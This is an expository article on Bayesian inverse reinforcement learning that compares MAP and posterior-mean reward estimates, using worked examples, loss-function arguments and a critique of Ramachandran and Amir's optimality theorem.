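# MAP estimation versus posterior-mean rewards in Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

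## Inferring a reward function from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring, from an expert's behaviour, the reward function that the expert is maximising. A reward function represents what an agent is trying to achieve by giving a number to each state, or to each state and action. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes down the reward function and an algorithm looks for the behaviour that collects the most reward over time. Stuart Russell introduced IRL under this name in 1998, though *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) traces essentially the same problem back to work on "inverse optimal control" in 1964.

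The method appeals to engineers when a reward is hard to write by hand but examples of good behaviour are easy to collect. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a car joining a congested motorway. A designer might reward the car for matching the speed of the traffic, find that it merges too close to the vehicle behind, add a term to correct this, and keep tuning. Recordings of real drivers on entry ramps already show the right balance between these goals. They also describe an early success in which researchers learned a helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features of flight and used the resulting reward to train a helicopter to perform advanced manoeuvres.

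Behaviour is usually consistent with more than one reward function, so Bayesian IRL infers a probability distribution over reward functions, called the posterior. Standard planning algorithms take one reward function as input, so a learner often reduces the posterior to a single point. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007), which introduced the approach, argued for using the posterior mean. *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2011) replied that the mean can lead a learner to contradict the expert it is supposed to copy, and argued for the most probable reward function instead, known as the maximum a posteriori (MAP) reward.

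### Markov decision processes

Nearly all of this literature models the expert's world as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function $R$, a transition function $T$ and a discount factor $\gamma$. The transition function $T(s,a,s')$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The process is called Markov because this probability depends only on the current state and action. A reward's value is multiplied by the discount factor, where $0 \le \gamma < 1$, for each step of delay.

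A policy $\pi$ is a rule that names an action for each state. Its value $V^\pi(s)$ is the total discounted reward that an agent can expect from state $s$ onwards if it follows $\pi$. The Q value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected total if the agent takes action $a$ first, whatever $\pi$ recommends, and follows $\pi$ from then on:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = R(s,a) + \sum_{s'} \gamma\,V^\pi(s')\,T(s,a,s')$$

The value of the policy in a state is the Q value of the action it names there, $V^\pi(s) = Q^\pi(s,\pi(s))$.

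An optimal policy has the highest possible value in every state. The symbols $V^*$ and $Q^*$ stand for the values under an optimal policy.

Suppose a cleaning robot can be either in a hall or at a charging dock. In either place it can stay or switch to the other, and both actions always succeed. A step that starts in the hall earns 0, a step that starts at the dock earns 1, and $\gamma$ is 0.5. The best policy is to go to the dock and stay there. From the dock this is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. From the hall it is worth 0 now plus half of 2, which is 1. If the robot stays in the hall for one step before following the policy, it gets half of 1, so $Q^*$(hall, stay) = 0.5, while $Q^*$(hall, switch) = 1. At the dock the Q values are 2 for staying and 1.5 for switching.

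In IRL the learner has everything in this description except the rewards, and it also has demonstrations $D$, a list of states and the actions the expert took in them. Ramachandran and Amir distinguish two tasks that use such data. Reward learning estimates the reward function itself, for instance to model how an animal learns or how an opponent plays poker. Apprenticeship learning seeks a policy that performs well under the expert's reward function. A learner could get a policy by copying the expert's actions directly, but a reward function transfers better when the environment changes, because the learner can use it to plan again.

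### Why the answer is not unique

Suppose the learner sees the robot go from the hall to the dock and stay there. Rewards of 1 for the dock and 0 for the hall fit this behaviour, as do 10 and 3, 0 and −5, or 0 and 0. If every state and action gives the same reward $c$, every policy has the same total discounted reward, $c/(1-\gamma)$, so all policies are optimal. A constant reward is therefore consistent with any behaviour.

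Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called this problem degeneracy. Collecting more demonstrations does not remove it. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, stress that the reward remains unidentifiable even for an observer with perfect information about optimal behaviour. The problem also extends beyond trivial solutions such as constant rewards. Ramachandran and Amir give a four-state example in which the expert's action in state $s_1$ leads back to $s_1$ with probability 0.4 and to $s_2$ or $s_3$ with probability 0.3 each. A large reward at $s_1$ would explain why the expert often returns there, but a large reward at $s_2$ or $s_3$ would be an equally reasonable explanation for the action.

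Ng and Russell also worked out exactly which reward functions fit a given policy. A policy $\pi$ is optimal if and only if no single change of action improves on it, which means $Q^\pi(s,a) \le V^\pi(s)$ for every state and action. Choi and Kim put this condition in matrix form. Write $R$ as one long vector with an entry for every pair of state and action. Let $E^\pi$ be the matrix that picks out the entries for the actions $\pi$ takes, $T^\pi$ the table of transition probabilities under $\pi$, and $T^a$ the table for always taking action $a$. The value of the policy satisfies $V^\pi = E^\pi R + \gamma T^\pi V^\pi$, and solving for it gives

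$$V^\pi = (I - \gamma T^\pi)^{-1} E^\pi R.$$

With the policy held fixed, then, value is a linear function of reward. The Q values of action $a$ are $R_a + \gamma T^a V^\pi$, where $R_a$ holds the rewards of that action. Requiring these to be no greater than $V^\pi$, and stacking the requirements for all the actions, produces

$$\left[\, I - (I_A - \gamma T)(I - \gamma T^\pi)^{-1} E^\pi \,\right] R \le 0,$$

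where $T$ is the stack of the tables $T^a$ and $I_A$ is a matching stack of identity matrices. Nothing inside the brackets depends on the reward. The condition is a list of linear inequalities, one per state and action, and each keeps the part of reward space on one side of a flat boundary through the origin. Choi and Kim call what remains the reward optimality region of $\pi$: the set of all reward functions under which $\pi$ is optimal. Other authors use other names for it, such as the "behavioral equivalence class" or, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026), the "feasible reward set".

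For the robot, the region can be worked out by hand. Let $h$ be the reward of the hall and $d$ that of the dock. Under the policy "go to the dock and stay", the dock is worth $2d$ and the hall $h + d$. Staying in the hall must not be better than leaving it, so $h + 0.5(h+d) \le h + d$, which simplifies to $h \le d$. The inequality for the dock simplifies to the same condition. The reward optimality region is therefore half of the plane, and the constant rewards lie along its edge, where $h = d$. Constant rewards also lie on the edge of every other policy's region. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, derive the inequalities for rewards that depend only on the state. Each of their inequalities compares the average value of the next state under two actions. A constant reward makes those averages equal, so the inequality holds with equality.

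Regions can be narrower than a half-plane. Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, draw one for a grid of six cells with an exit in the top left corner. Five cells are white, with reward $w_0$, and one is grey, with reward $w_1$. The policy takes the long way round from the top right corner to avoid the grey cell. With a discount factor of 0.9, the region is $w_0 \le 0$ and $w_1 \le 2.539\,w_0$. White cells must carry a penalty, or the robot would have no reason to leave, and the grey cell's penalty must be at least about two and a half times as large to justify the detour. A learner that sees only one route through the grid may infer a larger region. For example, a demonstration from a less informative starting cell shows only that grey is no better than white.

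### Prior, likelihood and posterior

The inequalities assume that the expert never errs. Real demonstrations contain mistakes and conflicting aims, and Zhu and colleagues warn that requiring strict optimality when the data are inconsistent is likely to produce a reward of zero everywhere, which is useless. Ramachandran and Amir used Bayes' theorem to replace the strict condition with a probabilistic one.

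Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning starts with a prior $P(R)$, a distribution over rewards that represents what is known before observing the expert. If all we know is that rewards lie within certain bounds, we can use a uniform prior. A Gaussian or Laplacian prior peaked at zero suits problems where most states have rewards near zero. For planning problems with a few goals and many low-reward states, Ramachandran and Amir suggest a Beta prior with peaks at the low and high ends of the range.

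Next comes the likelihood, the probability of the demonstrations if a given reward function is the true one. The usual choice is the Boltzmann likelihood, in which better actions are likelier but mistakes are possible:

$$P(D \mid R) = \prod_{(s,a)\in D} \frac{\exp(\beta Q^*(s,a;R))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta Q^*(s,a';R))}$$

The product reflects an assumption that the expert's policy does not change over time, so each choice is independent given the reward. The rationality coefficient is $\beta$. At $\beta = 0$ the expert picks actions at random, and as $\beta$ grows the probability concentrates on the best action. Other models of the expert give different likelihoods. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) mentions one in which the expert is rational except for sparse deviations.

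The sum in the denominator runs over all the actions available in the state. Ramachandran and Amir abbreviate it to $Z$, which makes it look like a constant, but it changes with the reward function. Adding 5 to every reward raises every Q value by $5/(1-\gamma)$. This increase cancels between the numerator and denominator, so the probabilities don't change. If the denominator were constant, the increased rewards would have a higher likelihood even though they imply the same behaviour.

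Bayes' theorem combines the two ingredients into the posterior:

$$P(R \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid R)\,P(R)}{P(D)}$$

The term $P(D)$ is the same for every reward function, so a learner that only wants to compare reward functions can ignore it.

One update for the robot goes as follows. The learner considers two candidates and gives each a prior probability of one half. Under the "dock" candidate the dock pays 1 and the hall 0, as before. Under the "zero" candidate nothing pays anything. The learner sees the robot, in the hall, switch to the dock, and it takes $\beta$ to be 2. Under the dock candidate the Q values in the hall are 1 for switching and 0.5 for staying, so the probability of the observed action is $e^2/(e^2 + e^1) = 0.731$. Under the zero candidate both Q values are 0 and the probability is 0.5. The posterior probability of the dock candidate is therefore

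$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.731}{0.5 \times 0.731 + 0.5 \times 0.5} = 0.594.$$

The same calculation with other values of $\beta$, and with the opposite observation, shows how much depends on that number:

| β | P(switch), dock candidate | Posterior of dock candidate if robot switches | Posterior of dock candidate if robot stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.731 | 0.594 | 0.350 |
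| 10 | 0.993 | 0.665 | 0.013 |

A learner that sets $\beta$ to 10 nearly rules out the dock candidate after a single action that might have been a slip, while one that sets it to 0 learns nothing. Choi and Kim (2015), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider a suitable value hard to choose by hand and infer it from the data along with the reward.

Unlike the inequalities, the Boltzmann model also helps with degeneracy. The zero reward lies in the reward optimality region of every policy, but under the Boltzmann model it makes the robot equally likely to choose either action, so consistent behaviour is evidence against it. If the learner sees the robot switch from the hall to the dock ten times, with $\beta = 2$, the probability of the dock candidate rises to 0.978.

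### Two ways to pick one reward function

The posterior mean reward is the average of all reward functions, weighted by their posterior probability. The MAP reward is the single reward function at which the posterior density is highest:

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \int R\,P(R\mid D)\,dR, \qquad R_{\text{MAP}} = \arg\max_R \left[\log P(D\mid R) + \log P(R)\right]$$

After the robot's first switch, the MAP reward is the dock candidate, which assigns 1 to the dock. The posterior mean assigns the dock 0.594, which matches neither candidate's value.

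The MAP and mean rewards can be further apart when the range of rewards is continuous. Suppose the hall's reward is still 0 and the dock's reward is an unknown number $\theta$, with a uniform prior between −1 and 1. The Q values of switching and staying differ by $\theta/2$, so with $\beta = 2$ the probability of a switch is $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. After one observed switch, the posterior density is also $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, which rises from 0.27 at $\theta = -1$ to 0.73 at $\theta = 1$. The MAP reward is therefore 1, the largest value the prior allows. The mean is only 0.16, because a good deal of the probability is still on negative rewards. After ten switches, the MAP reward is still 1 and the mean has risen to 0.73.

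Much of that gap is due to the prior. With a Gaussian prior of mean 0 and variance 1 instead of the uniform one, the MAP reward after one switch is 0.40 and the posterior mean is 0.41, because the posterior is now close to symmetrical. In all of these cases, both estimates give the dock a higher reward than the hall, so a robot planning with either would go to the dock. The choice of estimate changes what the learner does only when the two lead to different policies.

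Except in a few special cases, nobody can calculate the posterior exactly. To estimate the mean, a program draws many reward functions from the posterior, usually by a guided random walk called Markov chain Monte Carlo sampling, and averages them. To find the MAP reward, it can start from some reward function and follow the gradient of the posterior density uphill, or it can keep the most probable of the samples it has drawn. Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that one set of samples can supply both estimates.

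## Which estimate is closest to the true reward

Ramachandran and Amir give a separate argument for the posterior mean in each of their two tasks. In reward learning, where the goal is the reward function itself, a good estimate is one likely to be close to the expert's true reward. The best estimate therefore depends on the definition of closeness.

A loss function $L(R,\hat R)$ defines "closest" by measuring how bad it is to answer $\hat R$ when the true reward is $R$. The learner doesn't know $R$, so it averages the loss over the posterior and picks the $\hat R$ with the smallest average. This choice is called a Bayes estimator. *On Reparameterization Invariant Bayesian Point Estimates and Credible Regions* (2021) gives the standard results that squared error leads to the posterior mean, absolute error to the median, and all-or-nothing error to the mode, which is the MAP estimate.

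### Squared and absolute error

Let $m$ be the posterior mean and $r$ any candidate answer. Splitting $R - r$ into $(R-m) + (m-r)$ and expanding the square gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|R-r\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\|R-m\|^2 + 2\,(m-r)\cdot\mathbb{E}[R-m] + \|m-r\|^2.$$

The middle term is zero because the average of $R$ is $m$. The first term doesn't depend on $r$, and the last is smallest when $r = m$. The mean therefore minimises expected squared error for any posterior with a finite variance. Choi and Kim accept this, though they argue against the mean on other grounds.

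By the same formula, the expected squared error of any other estimate exceeds that of the posterior mean by the squared distance between them. In the cleaning robot example, with a uniform prior on the dock's reward between −1 and 1 and one observed switch to the dock, the posterior mean is 0.16 and its expected squared error is 0.31. The MAP estimate is 1, with an expected squared error of 1.02. That is about three times the expected squared error of a learner that ignored the demonstration and estimated 0, which is 0.33.

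The posterior median minimizes the expected absolute error. Raising the estimate slightly moves it away from the possible rewards below it and towards those above. This reduces the expected error as long as more than half of the probability lies above the estimate, so the best estimate has half of the probability on each side.

With several states, the total absolute error is the sum of the errors at each state, so taking the median of each state's reward separately minimizes the expected error. In the four-state example of Ramachandran and Amir, a large reward at any one of $s_1$, $s_2$ or $s_3$ would explain the expert's action. Suppose the learner is sure that exactly one of these states has a reward of 1, that all other rewards are 0, and that the three possibilities are equally likely. Each state then has a reward of 0 with probability at least two thirds, so the median is 0 everywhere,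 which makes every policy optimal. The median still has a lower expected absolute error than the mean, 1 compared with 1.33.

Ramachandran and Amir (2007) mistakenly print their squared-error loss without the square, as $\|R-\hat R\|_2$, which is the straight-line distance. The claim about the mean is false for that formula. Suppose a single unknown reward is 0 with probability 0.6 and 1 with probability 0.4. The mean is 0.4, and its expected distance from the truth is $0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.48$. Estimating 0 instead gives an expected distance of 0.4, which is smaller. With the square restored, the mean has the lower expected loss, 0.24 compared with 0.4.

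They call the loss "squared error", so they presumably meant to include the square. The omission doesn't matter when the posterior is symmetric about its mean, because the mean then minimises expected distance as well. But their experiments also report average straight-line distance from the true reward, and the mean is not always the best estimate by that measure.

### All-or-nothing error

When there are finitely many candidate rewards, the MAP estimate minimises the expected loss if the loss is 0 for the right answer and 1 for any wrong one. The expected loss is then the probability of being wrong, which is lowest for the most probable candidate.

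This doesn't carry over directly to continuous rewards, where any exact value has probability zero and every estimate therefore has the same expected loss of 1. The usual fix is to set the loss to 0 if the estimate is within a distance $\delta$ of the truth and 1 otherwise. The best estimate is then the centre of the ball of radius $\delta$ that holds the most probability. As $\delta$ shrinks, the average density inside a ball approaches the density at its centre, and textbooks commonly conclude that the best estimate approaches the MAP estimate.

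Bassett and Deride (2016), in *Maximum a Posteriori Estimators as a Limit of Bayes Estimators*, show that this conclusion is false in general. Their counterexample is a continuous density with a steep peak of height 1 at 0 and infinitely many plateaus near 1, 2, 3 and so on. The $n$th plateau has height $1 - 1/2^n$ and a width of about $1/2^n$, so the plateaus get narrower as their heights approach that of the peak. With $\delta = 1/32$, the density averages 0.83 over the interval around the peak and 0.94 over the best interval on the fourth plateau. Halving $\delta$ makes the fifth plateau the best place to guess, and the best guess keeps moving away from the MAP estimate as $\delta$ shrinks.

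Bassett and Deride also prove that the textbook argument works if, for some height, the region where the density exceeds that height is bounded and has an interior. This mild condition holds for any density with a single peak, meaning one that never rises again after falling, and for most posteriors in Bayesian IRL, even those with many peaks. A prior that confines rewards to a box keeps the region bounded, and a Gaussian prior makes the density approach zero far from the origin.

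The MAP estimate of a reward function usually minimises a strange kind of error. A reward just outside the tolerance counts as badly as the worst possible reward, and with many states almost all of the posterior probability is outside. Suppose that the posterior for a 16-state problem is an independent standard normal distribution in each state. The MAP reward is then 0 everywhere, and the probability that all 16 true rewards are within 0.1 of it is about $3 \times 10^{-18}$. *A Conceptual Introduction to Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (2017) explains that density is high immediately around the mode, but in more than a few dimensions that neighbourhood has too little volume to contribute much to any average. The posterior mean is also 0 everywhere in this example, so the true reward is just as unlikely to be very near it, but the argument for using the mean does not depend on the estimate being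 that accurate.

### Posteriors with several peaks

Ramachandran and Amir object to the MAP estimate because, they argue, the posterior in IRL typically has several peaks, and the highest peak represents the posterior less well than a measure of central tendency such as the mean. They don't prove that several peaks are typical, but their four-state example suggests how they could arise.

The objection is most convincing when the highest peak is narrow. Suppose the posterior for a state's reward puts 10% of its probability in a narrow peak at 0.8 (standard deviation 0.01) and 90% in a broad peak at −0.2 (standard deviation 0.2). The narrow peak is more than twice as high, so the MAP reward is 0.8, even though the true reward has a 76% probability of being negative. The posterior mean is −0.1, much closer to the broad peak.

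More states make this worse. In 16 dimensions, a peak half as wide as another in every direction must be $2^{16}$, or 65,536, times as high to hold as much probability. If it is only a thousand times as high, it will still be the MAP estimate but will hold about 1.5% as much probability as the broader peak.

The posterior mean, by contrast, can fall where the posterior has almost no probability. Suppose instead that the two peaks are equally narrow, with standard deviations of 0.1, and that 60% of the probability is around −0.8 and 40% around 0.8. The mean is then −0.16, which would make the state slightly bad, even though the learner is nearly certain that it is either quite bad or quite good.

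| Posterior | Estimate | Expected squared error | Probability that truth is within 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow and broad peaks | MAP, 0.8 | 0.94 | 10% |
| Narrow and broad peaks | Mean, −0.1 | 0.13 | 31% |
| Two equally narrow peaks | MAP, −0.8 | 1.03 | 41% |
| Two equally narrow peaks | Mean, −0.16 | 0.62 | under 0.00001% |

The mean necessarily has the lower squared error in both examples, but it may not be more representative. A biologist who wants to know which of two motives an animal has would learn little from their average and more from the peak that holds the most probability, which need not be the highest. Minimizing an all-or-nothing loss with a fixed tolerance of 0.1, rather than one that shrinks to zero, selects this peak in both examples, giving −0.2 in the first and −0.8 in the second. Ramachandran and Amir's objection therefore counts against choosing a peak by height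 alone, and it supports the mean only where a compromise between the peaks is useful.

### Dependence on coordinates

The MAP estimate also depends on how the learner writes the reward down. Suppose a reward function has one positive weight $w$, with posterior density $e^{-w}$. The density is highest at $w = 0$. Now describe the same posterior in terms of $u = \log w$. A density is probability per unit of length, and taking logarithms stretches some parts of the line more than others, so the formula needs a correction factor $dw/du = w$:

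$$p(u) = e^{-w}\,w = \exp(u - e^u).$$

This is highest where $1 - e^u = 0$, at $u = 0$, or $w = 1$. The same steps in terms of $1/w$ put the peak at $w = 2$. The learner's beliefs are the same in all three descriptions, but the most probable reward differs.

*Should We Learn Most Likely Functions or Parameters?* (2023) gives the general rule. A change of coordinates adds a term to the log density, and if the change is non-linear, this term varies from place to place and moves the maximum. MacKay (1998), in *Choice of Basis for Laplace Approximation*, makes the same point about MAP optimisation. Linear changes, such as measuring rewards in cents instead of dollars, do not move the maximum. A program can also search over $\log w$ for convenience without changing the MAP estimate, as long as it still scores each candidate by the density of $w$. The estimate changes when the density itself refers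 to the new coordinates, for example because somebody put a flat prior on $\log w$ when a flat prior on $w$ would have seemed just as natural.

The mean of $w$ is 1, and it stays 1 if the learner does the integral in terms of $u$:

$$\int_0^\infty w\,e^{-w}\,dw = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^u \exp(u-e^u)\,du = 1.$$

This advantage has a limit, because a learner could also average $\log w$ and convert the result back into a weight. That gives 0.56. *On Reparameterization Invariant Bayesian Point Estimates and Credible Regions* accordingly counts both the mean and the mode as dependent on coordinates, and in one dimension only the median escapes:

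| Quantity used | Mode, converted to $w$ | Mean, converted to $w$ | Median, converted to $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $w$ | 0 | 1 | 0.69 |
| $\log w$ | 1 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| $1/w$ | 2 | 0 (the mean of $1/w$ is infinite) | 0.69 |

The posterior mean and the MAP estimate both depend on the choice of coordinates, but for the mean that choice is an explicit part of the loss function, so the user can defend it. Averaging $\log w$, for example, minimises squared error in the logarithm of the weight. In IRL there is a good reason to average the reward itself, because the value of a fixed policy is linear in the reward and not in its logarithm. There is no similar reason to prefer particular coordinates when finding the posterior's peak.

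A MAP estimate can be defined in a way that avoids this problem. *Parametrization invariant interpretation of priors and posteriors* (2021) does so by measuring density against a volume that belongs to the space itself and doesn't change with the coordinates. *Invariant Bayesian estimation on manifolds* constructs invariant versions of both the MAP and the squared-error estimate. The learner still has to judge how to measure distances and volumes in the space of rewards, but that judgement is now explicit.

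### Distance between rewards as a measure

All of these losses, including the all-or-nothing one, score an estimate by its numerical distance from the true reward. Choi and Kim (2015) object that this distance can be meaningless, because slightly different rewards may lead to completely different policies and very different rewards may lead to the same one.

Suppose the robot's reward is 0 in the hall and 0.01 at the dock. The best policy is to go to the dock and stay. Swapping the two rewards moves the reward function by only 0.014, but the robot should then go to the hall instead. Raising the dock's reward from 0.01 to 1 moves the reward function by 0.99 but doesn't change the best policy. The comparison after one observed switch has the same problem, because the MAP reward has more than three times the mean's expected squared error but leads to the same policy.

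*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) shows that such cases exist for every nontrivial reward function. Multiplying a reward by a large enough positive constant moves it any distance without changing the ranking of any two policies. Multiplying it by a tiny $\epsilon$ and by $-\epsilon$ gives two almost identical rewards that rank all policies in opposite orders. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) raises the same objection to straight-line distance.

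Several researchers have designed better distances. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced EPIC, which first removes differences due to potential shaping. Potential shaping adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for each move from $s$ to $s'$, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state, and it never changes which policies are optimal. EPIC then measures how strongly the two remaining rewards correlate, and the resulting distance puts an upper limit on the value lost by optimising one reward instead of the other. A later distance, DARD, also uses the environment's transition probabilities, and *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it as more predictive than EPIC.

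Skalse and colleagues found that EPIC's limit on the loss grows with the numerical size of the reward, so two rewards can have a small EPIC distance even when the loss is large relative to the range of values that policies can achieve. Their family of distances, STARC, uses the same standard reward to represent all rewards that differ only in ways that don't affect the ranking of policies. It then divides each standard reward by its size and measures the distance between the results. The STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies identically, and it gives both upper and lower bounds on the relative loss.

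In a test on 49,152 pairs of rewards in random MDPs with 32 states and 4 actions, the correlation between distance and value lost was 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD and 0.86 for a comparable STARC distance. The proof that the posterior mean is best doesn't apply to these measures. For example, if the loss is the squared Euclidean distance between standardised rewards, the best non-zero estimate comes from standardising each reward in the posterior and then averaging.

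For some experts, no method can reliably get close to the true reward. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study an observer who watches an agent that is still learning what to do. In one version, the agent's average shortfall from the best action goes to zero over time, and the observer knows nothing else about how it chooses. The observer can work out which action is best by predicting that it is the agent's latest one. But for any method of estimating the rewards themselves, there is an agent for which the total error grows in proportion to time, because an agent that settles on the best action need not reveal how much better that action is than the others.

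The result is different if the agent's choices converge to the Boltzmann model. How often the agent picks each action then carries information about the size of the rewards, and the observer's average error shrinks, provided the observer knows the sum of the rewards. In Bayesian IRL, too, demonstrations carry information about reward magnitudes only because of the Boltzmann likelihood, so estimates of those magnitudes are only as reliable as the assumption that the expert follows the Boltzmann model.

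## Which estimate gives the best policy

In apprenticeship learning the learner can do without a distance between rewards, because its goal is a policy that performs well under the expert's true reward. Ramachandran and Amir measure performance by policy loss, the value that a policy gives up compared with the best policy for the true reward. In state $s$ the loss is $V^*(s;R)-V^\pi(s;R)$, which is never negative. They combine the losses in all the states into one number with a $p$-norm:

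$$L_p(R,\pi) = \Big(\sum_s \big(V^*(s;R)-V^\pi(s;R)\big)^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

For $p=1$ this is the sum of the losses. For $p=2$ it is the square root of the sum of their squares, and for $p=\infty$ it is the largest loss in any state.

The learner doesn't know the true reward, so it looks for the policy with the smallest expected loss under the posterior. Ramachandran and Amir claim in their Theorem 3 that, for every $p$, this is the mean-optimal policy, meaning the policy that is optimal for the posterior mean reward. Most of their proof is sound, but the result doesn't hold for every $p$.

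### Why the mean reward is enough

The proof starts from the fact that the value of a fixed policy is linear in the reward. When rewards depend only on the state, $V^\pi = (I-\gamma T^\pi)^{-1}R$. The row of the inverse matrix for state $s$ contains the weights $w(s,\pi)$, one for each state the agent might visit from $s$, so $V^\pi(s) = w(s,\pi)\cdot R$.

The weights are discounted visit counts. When the cleaning robot starts in the hall, goes to the dock and stays, its one step in the hall has weight 1. Its later steps at the dock have weights 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, which also add up to 1. The value is therefore $h+d$, whatever the rewards $h$ and $d$ are. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) writes the value of a policy in the same way for rewards that also depend on the action, with one count for each state-action pair.

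The average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages, so

$$\mathbb{E}[V^\pi(s;R)] = \mathbb{E}[w(s,\pi)\cdot R] = w(s,\pi)\cdot\mathbb{E}[R] = V^\pi(s;R_{\text{mean}}).$$

A policy's expected value under the posterior equals its value under the mean reward, whatever the posterior's shape. A mean that falls between two narrow peaks is almost certainly not the true reward, but it still gives the correct expected value for every policy.

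Every finite MDP has at least one policy that is optimal from every state. For the MDP with the mean reward, such a policy is the mean-optimal policy, so it has the highest expected value in every state. The other term in the loss, $V^*(s;R)$, doesn't depend on the learner's policy, so the mean-optimal policy also has the smallest expected loss in every state.

This reasoning works only for a fixed policy. The optimal value $V^*(s;R)$ is the highest of many linear functions, one per policy, and its average can be greater than the optimal value under the mean reward. The difference,

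$$\mathbb{E}[V^*(s;R)] - V^*(s;R_{\text{mean}}),$$

is the expected loss that remains even with the best policy, because the learner has to act without knowing which reward is true.

### An example with three actions

A learner has to choose once between actions A, B and C. It considers two reward functions, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4:

| Action | Value under reward 1 (probability 0.6) | Value under reward 2 (probability 0.4) | Expected value | Expected loss |
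|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| B | 8 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 4 | 6 |

The MAP reward is reward 1, so a learner that uses it picks A. Averaged over the posterior, the three actions are worth 6, 8 and 4, so a learner that uses the mean reward picks B. B isn't the best action under either reward, but it is never worth more than 2 less than the best action, while A is worth 10 less if reward 2 is true.

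The MAP reward contains no information about how bad A would be under reward 2. If A were worth −100 under that reward instead of 0, its expected value would be −34, but the MAP learner would still choose it. The learner's loss can grow without limit as A's value under reward 2 falls.

The advantage of the mean shrinks as evidence accumulates. Once the probability of reward 1 exceeds 0.8, A is worth more than 8 on average and both learners choose it. A is also the better choice at a probability of 0.6 if the all-or-nothing loss is applied to actions instead of rewards, so that only picking the best action counts, because A has a 60% chance of being the best action and B has none.

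### One planning problem instead of many

Without the theorem, a program would have to search for the policy with the smallest average loss over the posterior. With 16 states and 4 actions, there are $4^{16}$ policies, more than four billion. The program would also need the optimal value for every reward function it considered. Ramachandran and Amir's theorem lets the program average the rewards over the posterior and then solve a single planning problem to find the optimal policy for that average.

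Planning separately for each sampled reward and keeping the policy that does best on average takes more computation than planning once for the posterior-mean reward, and it can give a worse policy. In the three-action example, this method would compare A with C and never consider B.

The saving applies only to the last step. Drawing samples from the posterior still involves planning, because the Boltzmann likelihood depends on $Q^*$.

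An average of finitely many samples also differs a little from the true mean, but the resulting loss in value is bounded. If the estimated reward is within $\epsilon$ of the mean in every state, no policy's value changes by more than $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The optimal policy for the estimate therefore has an expected value within $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ of the best. With $\gamma=0.9$ and errors of up to 0.01, the loss is at most 0.2.

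### Moving to a new environment

The proof uses the transition probabilities of the environment where the learner will act, which may differ from the one where the expert gave the demonstrations. If the learner knows the new transition function, it can plan again with the same mean reward.

With a uniform prior and one observed switch, the MAP reward for the cleaning robot's dock is 1 and the posterior mean is 0.16. In the old building, the robot goes to the dock under either estimate. In a new building, the hall also leads to a window that gives a known reward of 0.5 per step. With a discount factor of 0.5, going from the hall to a place with reward $r$ and staying there is worth $r$. A robot that plans with the mean reward goes to the window and gets 0.5, while one that plans with the MAP reward goes to the dock, which is worth 0.16 on average. After ten observed switches, the mean for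 the dock is 0.73, and both robots go there.

Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider a set of possible environments. They use Bayesian regret, the expected policy loss from a given distribution of starting states. They prove that if some policy achieves zero Bayesian regret in each environment, then the posterior mean reward leads to an optimal policy in all of them. Loss is never negative, so zero Bayesian regret requires zero loss for practically every reward that the posterior allows.

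When the regret isn't zero, the mean reward still gives the best policy for the learner's current beliefs, but that policy may be poor. Kleine Buening and colleagues illustrate this with a maze that has three goals. An expert in a fixed maze walks to the nearest goal every time, so the learner gets no evidence about where the other two are. If a wall later blocks the nearest goal, the mean reward is of little help in finding another.

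They choose the expert's next maze by finding the environment whose best policy has the highest Bayesian regret. By the theorem, the best policy for each candidate environment is the mean-optimal one. In their test, the learner saw two demonstrations in each of three mazes. The posterior mean reward then showed all three goals and most of the lava, while three rounds in one fixed maze didn't reveal all the goals.

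### The claim about every norm

The last step of Ramachandran and Amir's proof goes from the expected value in each state to the expected norm of the losses. They observe that $V^*(s;R) \ge V^\pi(s;R)$ for all states and rewards, and conclude that the mean-optimal policy minimises the expected norm for every $p$. For $p=1$ this is correct, because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations:

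$$\mathbb{E}\sum_s \big(V^*(s;R)-V^\pi(s;R)\big) = \sum_s \mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s;R)-V^\pi(s;R)\big].$$

The mean-optimal policy minimises every term on the right, so it minimises their total and any weighted total, such as one that weights each state by the probability of starting there.

For other values of $p$, the norm is not a sum, so the expectation can't move inside it. The expected norm depends on which losses occur together under the same reward, and the expected loss in each state doesn't determine that.

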